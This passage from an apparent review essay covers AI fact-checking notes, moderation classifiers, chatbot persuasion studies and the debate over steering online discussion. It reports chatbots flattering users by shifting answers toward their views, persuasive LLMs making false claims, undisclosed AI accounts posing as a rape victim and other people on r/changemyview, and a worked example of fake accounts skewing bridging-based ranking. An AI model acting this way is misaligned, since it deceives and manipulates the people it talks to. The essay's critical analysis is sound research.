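The best evidence on quality comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI was at a disadvantage because it could write only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and X's scoring formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

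Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings, which run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful). Neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly the same amount. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, even though X labels them as AI-written. When Li and Bakker included only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher.

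Raters judge whether a note is helpful, though, and a system trained to win their approval could learn to avoid posts on which they will never agree. The Community Writer's second step selects posts likely to earn a published note, so it may direct effort away from the most divisive claims. A company that writes half of the visible notes also has a good deal of influence over which claims get corrected, although Miller and colleagues stress that users, not the platform, decide what X shows.

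### Meta's version

Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note does not reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating did under the old programme. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, without yet showing them to the public there.

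Meta says that 1.4 million contributors have produced more than 50,000 notes and that over 200 million Americans saw one in July 2026. Mündges points out that people can see a note without learning from it. He also contrasts the notes with the 49 million items that received fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. This comparison overstates the difference because the European figure includes automatic labels on copies of the same claim. Still, copies matter when hundreds of pages post the same false story. Meta now lets contributors extend a note to identical or nearly identical posts, but they have to approve the extension first.

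On Instagram, only 3.0% of the posts that AFP had debunked carried a note, according to Indicator. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as the old American programme did, and that its system is younger than X's. Both figures may be right if volunteers mostly annotate posts that professional fact-checkers would have left alone. This explanation fits the 6,519 notes that Mantzarlis (2026) collected from the month before the 2026 midterm elections for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had once exempted from fact-checking, but many offered opinions or needless context.

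Outsiders can say little more, because Meta publishes only the notes from the previous 24 hours, whereas X releases all its notes and ratings. Even the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, could not conclude in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* whether the notes work, because Meta had given it only high-level figures in confidence. The board doubted that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. In September 2026 it asked Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

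### How a classifier decides what to remove

Unlike notes, automated moderation can remove a post. Many filters rely on a toxicity classifier, which gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used classifier, Detoxify. Its developers trained it to predict the share of human raters who called a comment toxic, so if seven out of ten did, the target score was 0.7.

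The score is therefore a prediction of how people would react to the wording. The reply calling cyclists parasites might get 0.8, while a sarcastic reply with no rude words might get 0.1, even if it is crueller. The platform removes comments that score above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7, or sends them to a person for review. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent comments.

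Even an accurate classifier makes mostly wrong accusations when abuse is rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 comments break the rules, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of comment:

| | Break the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged comments, or 16%, are violations. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments, but acceptable comments outnumber violations 99 to 1. A stricter threshold might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable comments. It would then flag 17,900 comments, of which 8,000, or 45%, would be violations. Another 2,000 violations would stay up.

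Some kinds of violation are much rarer than 1%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% of views, rather than of posts. If 0.15% of comments broke a rule, the 95% classifier would be right about fewer than 3% of the comments it flagged.

Arora and colleagues found the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent LLM, to judge whether an existing note from X also applied to a post on Bluesky. In a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, 96% of the matches it proposed were correct. On a real stream of posts, where true matches are rare, 73% of the whole system's proposed matches were correct. A vendor that reports accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore reporting performance on a much easier task than the platform's.

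### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. This was partly because the human raters who labelled the training data had misread the dialect. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

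If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable comments by one group and 5% of everyone else's, that group would lose acceptable comments at twice the rate. Older classifiers also tended to flag comments just for containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", which made it harder to discuss prejudice. Developers can reduce this error, and Wang and colleagues used a version of Detoxify designed to do so.

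LLMs can take more context into account, but their results vary between models. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems, several of them LLMs, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often scored the same sentence very differently, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. How well a platform protects a group can therefore depend on which company's model it uses. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so its scores are out of date, but a platform that switches models could still change its rules in practice without announcing it.

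LLMs may be more useful for measuring a debate than for moderating it. Puschmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can recognise storytelling, emotion, civility and reasoning, and applied the best candidate to 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. Public figures were mostly civil and rational. Other users joked more and engaged more with each other, but they were also uncivil more often, so a filter based only on civility would affect them most.

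### Why unequal sanctions do not prove bias

Differences in how platforms treat each party's supporters need more careful interpretation, because the supporters may behave differently. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one.

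But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This might have reflected the raters' politics, so the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans only. The difference remained, and they found a similar pattern in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries.

A platform can apply the same rule to everyone and still suspend more users from one party. Suppose each party has 1,000 users, and the platform suspends anyone who shares more than ten links to sites that both parties distrust. If 40 users in one party and 10 in the other do so, the first party will have four times as many suspensions. To detect bias, an auditor would have to check whether one party's users were punished more than the other's for doing the same thing.

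Mosleh and colleagues could not see why Twitter had suspended each account, so they did not show that it was fair. Some bias could exist on top of the difference in behaviour. Their result shows only that unequal numbers of suspensions do not by themselves prove unequal treatment. The same reasoning applies to dialects, but there the researchers compared errors on comments of similar offensiveness, which is the kind of evidence a claim of bias needs.

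### Political comments after ChatGPT

Users also bring AI into debates by asking chatbots to write or polish their comments. Wang and colleagues studied this on Reddit's largest political forum, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They compared the months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. For example, if liberals' comments moved 0.001 to the left in the earlier winter and 0.004 in the later one, the researchers would attribute the extra 0.003 to ChatGPT.

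Wang and colleagues scored comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". After the launch, comments by liberal users moved 0.003 further left and comments by conservative users moved 0.003 further right. Toxicity also fell by about 0.002 in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that discussion became more polarised on the issues but more civil.

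They present these as substantial effects, with the political shift equivalent to moving a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Both effects are tiny on the original scales. The fall in toxicity was only about 1% of the average score of 0.173. When most scores are close together, a small change can move a comment past many others, which is little indication of whether a reader would notice.

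#### Detecting AI help

Nobody recorded who had used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of it in the comments. AI-assisted comments tend to be longer, use more passive verbs and contain more predictable wording. The researchers measured predictability with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used an OpenAI detector to estimate the probability that a human wrote each comment. For some analyses, they treated the 30% of comments with the lowest detector scores as AI-assisted.

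The detector looks unreliable for this purpose. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, although most of the comments dated from before ChatGPT existed. Random errors do average out over millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues argue, but systematic errors don't. If the detector mistakes long, formal comments for AI writing, a shift towards such comments would look like a rise in AI use.

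Changes over time are more informative than the labels. After the launch, less active users wrote longer and more predictable comments, and most of the political shift appeared in these comments. Comments labelled as AI-assisted also moved closer to the position they were answering. On a forum where people often reply to allies, that would make both camps more extreme, although replies to opponents would become more moderate. This fits the sycophancy that researchers have suspected in ordinary chatbots.

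#### Other explanations

The greater civility is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. It was clearest among the most active users, who showed little sign of using AI, and it also appeared in comments that the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms. People may instead have calmed down after the midterm elections on 8 November 2022. The comparison year had no midterms, so subtracting its change would not remove this effect.

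The researchers tested whether other events explain the political shift by moving the supposed launch date three weeks, six months and a year earlier. They found no similar polarisation, which counts against the elections as the cause of the shift, but the tests they describe cover political slant and not toxicity. Events after the launch, such as the long fight over the Speaker of the House in January 2023, could also have changed which phrases people used.

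Even if ChatGPT caused both changes, the toxicity result is weak evidence about affective polarisation. Hostile language fell by almost the same amount when conservatives answered other conservatives (0.0058) as when they answered liberals (0.0055). That looks like a general change of tone, and people can write more politely to their opponents without disliking them any less. The data also stop three months after the launch, when few people had used a chatbot and the models were far weaker than today's.

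## Evidence that AI and ranking can steer opinion, by design or by accident

If ChatGPT changed political debate on Reddit, nobody intended it to. But people who control such tools could also use them to push opinion in a direction they choose. Experiments now provide strong evidence that the tools can do this, and several attempts to use them this way on the real public are well documented. There is little proof that any of these attempts changed public opinion. Proving that would require measuring what the public thinks.

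### How far a chatbot can move political views

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 LLMs for an average of nine minutes. Each LLM argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Across all the versions tested, agreement with the assigned position rose by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Among people who had disagreed at first, it rose by 15.2 points. If opponents of closing the high street start at an average of 30, a shift of that size takes them to about 45, and many would still be opposed.

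Using larger models and tailoring arguments to the individual both added little persuasive effect, although both are common worries. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the person added 0.4. The developer's later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A campaign that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need a leading AI company's cooperation.

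The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

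The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 25 in a few minutes. An accurate chatbot could then be almost as persuasive as an inaccurate one, but whoever runs it would not make it more persuasive by checking its facts.

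#### Against debaters and canvassers

In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with skilled human persuaders. The LLMs beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an LLM, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

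The LLMs' advantage seems to come from giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an LLM to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

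#### What remains after months

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 project, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of about 2 points from one conversation is small, but it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. People who use a chatbot every week might also have many such conversations.

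AI can also shift people's views of candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real campaign.

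All these experiments show that AI can persuade people. Like the earlier chatbot experiments, they relied on paid participants and measured policy views or support for candidates, not dislike of the other side. Persuasion on this scale could also widen issue polarisation, for example if each party ran a chatbot that talked only to its own supporters.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

Autocomplete suggestions that favour one side may be harder to notice than a chatbot's arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to suggest text for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

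Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 2,582 people and several political issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text shifted attitudes less, so the effect did not come only from seeing new arguments.

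This matters for AI coaches. The coach in the gun-law chats changed only the tone of messages. If a company's coach also suggested reasons, and did so more fluently for one side, it could shift opinions while everyone involved believed it was making messages more polite. The experiments again show that assistants can shift opinions, but they don't measure how biased the assistants on the market are.

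### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. If a comment succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". In April 2025 the forum's moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for about four months, against the forum's rules. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments.

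According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, the researchers had an LLM guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another LLM used these guesses to tailor its argument.

The researchers reported in their draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote the AI comments. In their reply to the moderators, they apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unrealistic. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

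The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication. The university told them it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. It later said that its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It added that the committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university.

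The case documents an attempt to change the opinions of people who had not agreed to take part, and gives some evidence of an effect. That effect is easy to overstate, because posters on this forum have asked for counterarguments, giving a delta takes little effort, and nobody checked whether posters still held their new view a week later. Users' failure to notice the accounts is more worrying, because people on this forum read arguments closely.

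### How fake participants could distort a mediated debate

A tool that looks for agreement depends on the people it listens to being real. In the Polis example, a proposal to close the street scored 0.13 because the smaller cluster of 20 residents rejected it, while a rule letting deliveries in before ten scored 0.57. Suppose ten fake accounts end up in the small cluster, approve the closure and reject the delivery rule:

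- Closure: 80/82 × 13/32 = 0.40
- Delivery rule: 61/82 × 17/32 = 0.40

Ten accounts among 110 have erased the delivery rule's lead. They would have changed a simple vote count much less. Bridging-based ranking gives extra weight to a minority's approval, so a fake account has more influence in a small group. An attacker could instead use fake accounts that reject everything to make two camps appear to have nothing in common.

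A live discussion is vulnerable to fake members in other ways. An AI facilitator that restates whatever members propose may make a fake member's demand the starting figure for everyone else's bargaining, much as repetition seems to have shifted money in the charity experiment. A fake member could also insult the others until they left. In a group of five, one fake member has a fifth of the votes and can supply a fifth of the text an AI mediator uses to draft its statement.

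These weaknesses in the designs show that manipulation is possible. Simulations of Community Notes also suggest this, as does the Zurich case, where AI accounts passed as members for months. A successful attack on a real deliberation might leave no trace except unusually high agreement, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

### China's rules for recommendation algorithms

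China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", a phrase for uplifting content that suits the Communist Party. Platforms must show such content in the most visible places, including the first screen, trending searches and pop-up windows. They must also detect and stop illegal content, and register with the internet regulator any algorithm that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

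The same rules contain protections that many Western critics of social media want. Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use fake accounts or manipulate trending lists. In late 2024 the regulator began a campaign that also told platforms to prevent "information cocoons", the Chinese term for echo chambers. Platforms can therefore be required both to prevent echo chambers and to promote the government's line, and outsiders cannot easily tell which requirement has changed a particular feed.

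China extended this approach to chatbots in 2023, when new rules required AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The rules have affected how models respond. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about 33% of requests on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

The rules are direct evidence of an attempt to steer opinion, and the refusals show that it affects what users can read. The effect on opinion is much harder to establish, because censorship, state media and schools all favour the same views as the ranking. There is also no comparable Chinese public that uses feeds without this ranking, and people may not tell a pollster what they think of the government.

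### Owners' control of X and TikTok

A platform's owner can change how posts are ranked without publishing a rule. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported, based on interviews and internal documents, that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier, had complained after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. This is the best-documented case of an owner using ranking to promote himself, and the change affected what people saw.

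Claims about later favouritism are less certain. A 2024 working paper by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from about 13 July 2024, more than views of other prominent accounts did. They suspected a change to the algorithm. But on 13 July a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump within the hour, which would have drawn attention to Musk under any ranking. In 2025 French prosecutors opened an investigation into alleged manipulation of X's algorithm. X called the investigation politically motivated.

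The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to showing an effect, but it could not show whether anybody intended the conservative shift. There is evidence that X's owner intervened and evidence of an effect on opinion, but they concern different things, and nobody has shown that the intervention caused the effect.

The documented change at TikTok is in who controls it. A 2024 American law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the US version because legislators feared the Chinese government could use the app to influence Americans. A new joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and decide its own moderation policies.

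Within days, users complained that posts critical of the Trump administration were getting no views. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. Either an outage or suppression can produce zero views. The fear about the old owner and the complaint about the new ones both concern the owner's ability to control what users see, but neither shows that anyone used it to change opinion.

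Chatbot companies have similar power, and their use of it is harder to trace. Metaxa and Engler put the same questions to several models every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion, then returned to normal a week later. They stress that such data cannot show whether the cause was a company decision or something more mundane. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could also favour some campaigns over others by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

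An owner who uses an AI to steer opinion too obviously may lose influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was biased. Owners who want to steer opinion therefore have a reason to do it quietly.

### Whether chatbots draw people towards the centre

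Chatbots could also steer opinion without anyone planning it, because so many people now ask them about politics. In a March 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Several writers argued in 2026 that chatbots could undo some of the division that these writers blame on social media.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls LLMs a "converging" medium, like American television news when there were only three networks. His example is Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot dead in Minneapolis. When people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which was unwelcome to many of Musk's followers. Other companies' models answered similarly. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls LLMs "a technocratising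 force" that returns influence to experts. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that AI companies have a commercial reason to provide accurate answers, because their most important customers, businesses, need them.

#### The *Financial Times* simulation

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to quantify the idea. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the work, describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had LLMs play users, gave half of them political views based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards moderate, expert-aligned positions.

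Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has little basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from the 2025 persuasion experiments, where the LLMs had instructions to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots.

The formula also favours convergence. Suppose two users sit at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the chatbot answers 5 to both, they move to 1.8 and 8.2, and the gap falls from 8 to 6.4. If it panders by answering 3 to the first and 7 to the second, they move to 1.4 and 8.6, and the gap still falls, to 7.2. If it agrees with each of them completely, the gap stays at 8. The gap can widen only if the chatbot is more extreme than its users. Real people, however, may become surer and more extreme when a confident voice agrees with them, as members of like-minded groups do. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing chatbots' answers, but it cannot show how those answers affect people.

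#### Same answer or tailored answer

Whether chatbots bring people together depends partly on whether they tell everyone the same thing. Matthews assumes that they mostly do until a user supplies a lot of context, though he admits that sycophancy makes him less sure. *AI Pandering* suggests that chatbots adapt their answers with much less context. In the study, LLMs posed as users with various political leanings and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

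Both accounts can be right about different uses. A single question about a video may get much the same answer whoever asks it, while a long conversation gives the model more information about what the user would like to hear. Metaxa and Engler note that most large chatbots now also draw on earlier conversations, so the model may have plenty of context even for a short question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a 2026 overview, cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted them more.

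LLMs may be more receptive to some users' political views than to others'. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), LLMs in simulated debates adopted the position of left-leaning users more readily than that of right-leaning ones. Further training on different political material could substantially change this, so later models may not show the same pattern.

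Chatbots also may not hold centrist views for people to move towards. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 LLMs with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the LLMs' average lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics cancelled out. For example, on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot at 9 on immigration and 1 on taxes averages 5, but a moderate user who adopted both views would become more extreme on both topics. In their experiment, LLMs could also pass on their preferences to people who had only asked for information.

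#### What happened to real users

In the most direct test so far with real people, Hewitt and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots left the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged. The standard deviation of opinions on the American political questions grew by 0.11 points on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The growth was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel. These results are evidence against strong convergence from a ten-minute chat, but they are too weak to show that chatbots divide people.

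It does not test Kotran's main argument, though, which is about what chatbots replace. If someone asks a chatbot about a shooting instead of reading fifty furious replies, even a slightly sycophantic answer could leave them less hostile. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to get their news from a chatbot or from their usual feed for several months, and measuring their policy views and their feelings towards the other party.

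#### The cost of sameness

If chatbots do bring opinions together, they may also bring back the old broadcast networks' bias towards conventional wisdom. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on air. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, expects a similar bias from chatbots, because they give the most likely answer based on their training data.

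Some evidence already suggests that AI makes people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions pulled Indian authors towards Western ways of writing. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), they described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms. The suggestions changed what people wrote even about their own lives, a subject on which they had far more knowledge than the model could supply.

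## Is it legitimate to steer debate towards less hostility?

A ranking that moves insults down a feed still steers people, even if the aim is only to make them less hostile. Most people would mind this less than a platform owner secretly promoting himself, but perhaps only because they like the aim. People whose posts lose readers under the new ranking deserve a better justification than the popularity of its aim.

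### The argument for intervening

The argument below draws mainly on Ovadya and Thorburn and on a policy brief by Ovadya for Harvard's Ash Center:

1. Every feed has to rank posts in some way.
2. No ranking is neutral, because each one rewards some kinds of political behaviour more than others.
3. The usual target, engagement, has social costs.
4. A platform may therefore choose a less divisive target.

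An AI facilitator or coach needs a different justification from a feed's ranking algorithm. Feeds have to rank because, as *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) points out, there is far more content than anyone could read, so platforms have to select. Even newest-first is a ranking, and it favours people who post often. Residents, however, can discuss the high street without an AI facilitator. The simplest justification for using one is that the people in the conversation asked for the help.

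No ranking is neutral in its effects, since any order of posts helps some authors and hurts others. But ranking rules differ in how much they depend on what people say. If the chair of a public meeting calls speakers in the order they raised their hands, she will favour confident people, but she has not judged anyone's contribution. If she calls the calmest speakers first, she has judged how people express themselves, and the angry ones can fairly ask why. A feed that demotes contempt makes the same kind of judgement, whereas a chronological feed does not.

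The strength of the claim about social costs depends on which costs it includes. Engagement-based ranking seems to make feeds nastier. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) reports that when Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, angry reactions fell by more than half, and bullying and inaccurate information also declined.

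According to Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nikolas Kirby goes much further, arguing that states may regulate engagement-based ranking because it drives affective polarisation, which destroys the trust that democracy needs. Brown cautions that the link between ranking and polarisation is hard to establish, and researchers also dispute whether affective polarisation weakens democratic norms. A more hostile feed is reason enough for a company to change its own ranking, but it is a much weaker basis for a law that forces every company to do so.

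### Why a good aim is not enough

The last step is the weakest. If no option is neutral, choosing a target is not wrong in itself, but good intentions don't make every target acceptable. The chair has to call someone first, but that doesn't entitle her to start with supporters of the closure because she thinks a quick agreement would be good for the town. China's regulators presumably also believe that the "positive energy" they require is good for society.

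Steering debate away from hostility can harm the people whose posts are demoted, even if the aim is benign. Brown argues that demotion can be as serious as removal, because people speak to reach others. Piccardi and colleagues' extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. If a platform did that for every user, a hostile post that would have reached 10,000 people would reach about 900. Brown does not think anyone has a right to a large audience, since readers are free to ignore what bores them. But anyone who objects to platforms removing posts at will should also object to them demoting posts at will.

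Ovadya and Thorburn reply that engagement-based ranking rarely faced this much scrutiny before platforms adopted it, and that doing nothing also has risks. That is fair, and it means a platform can't defend its present ranking as the natural state of things. But a bad default doesn't justify every alternative, so a platform that wants to rank for less hostility should be able to explain why a milder change, such as letting users pick their own ranking, would not be enough.

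### Conflict as a way to win change

A calmer debate can suit people who already have what they want. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) argues that every consensus is a temporary product of power and leaves somebody out. In her view, people hold values that reasoning can't reconcile, so conflict is permanent, and democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this struggle agonism. She thinks too much emphasis on consensus is dangerous, because people lose interest in politics or put their passions into causes that democratic procedures can't handle.

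This is a stronger objection to an AI mediator that rewards agreement than to a calmer feed, because a feed full of fierce disagreement without contempt would be close to what Mouffe wants. The feeling thermometer doesn't measure her aim, since someone can rate the other party at 10 out of 100 and still defend its right to campaign, while someone else can rate it at 50 and not care if the government bans it. Questions about opponents' rights would measure it better, and experiments that warmed people's feelings have often failed to change their answers to such questions.

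Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, argues that Mouffe's theory contradicts itself, because giving reasons why universal rational agreement is impossible means seeking the kind of agreement the theory rules out. Knops would keep Mouffe's warning as a stage of deliberation in which, once a group agrees, someone asks whom the agreement leaves out and the group tries again. Gürsözlü, a critic of Knops, answers that Mouffe offers her theory as one political project among others, not as a neutral truth. Both readings have similar implications for the design of a mediator, since people who reject a group's statement need a way to reopen it.

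Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, object to treating polarisation as the main problem. Movements for equality often polarise a country because they threaten the status of dominant groups. The civil rights movement did so, and Black Lives Matter, which campaigns against police violence and racism, met an intense backlash from white Americans. In the less polarised America that many researchers look back to, both parties generally upheld white authoritarian rule in the South. A feeling thermometer can't capture this because it measures how far apart two groups are, not what either group wants.

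Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarisation is dangerous when people stop treating opponents as legitimate or stop expecting fair elections. They still think platforms should aim for democracy rather than cohesion, and they warn that dampening emotional content can hurt movements that rely on moral language.

The history of these movements shows that a rise in polarisation is not always bad. It doesn't show that contempt helped them, and they were often the targets of contempt themselves. The alternative also has a difficulty, because somebody has to decide which movements are democratic. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri think that platforms are not equipped to judge who is right, and that nobody should give them that power.

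### Changing how people fight

Conflict transformation, an approach from professional peacebuilding, aims to lower hostility by changing how people fight, without choosing a winner or trying to end the conflict. Stray and colleagues adopt it as the goal of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri set out the theory. In constructive conflict, people argue about issues and recognise each other's dignity. In destructive conflict, they treat opponents as enemies and use threats instead of persuasion, and the quarrel can outlast its original cause. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that suppressing all conflict would be authoritarian, while supporting every side would let the conflict escalate unchecked, so a platform should instead reward constructive conflict over destructive conflict.

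In the thread about the high street, a furious post from a driver whose business depends on the road could stay at the top, while the reply calling cyclists parasites would drop.

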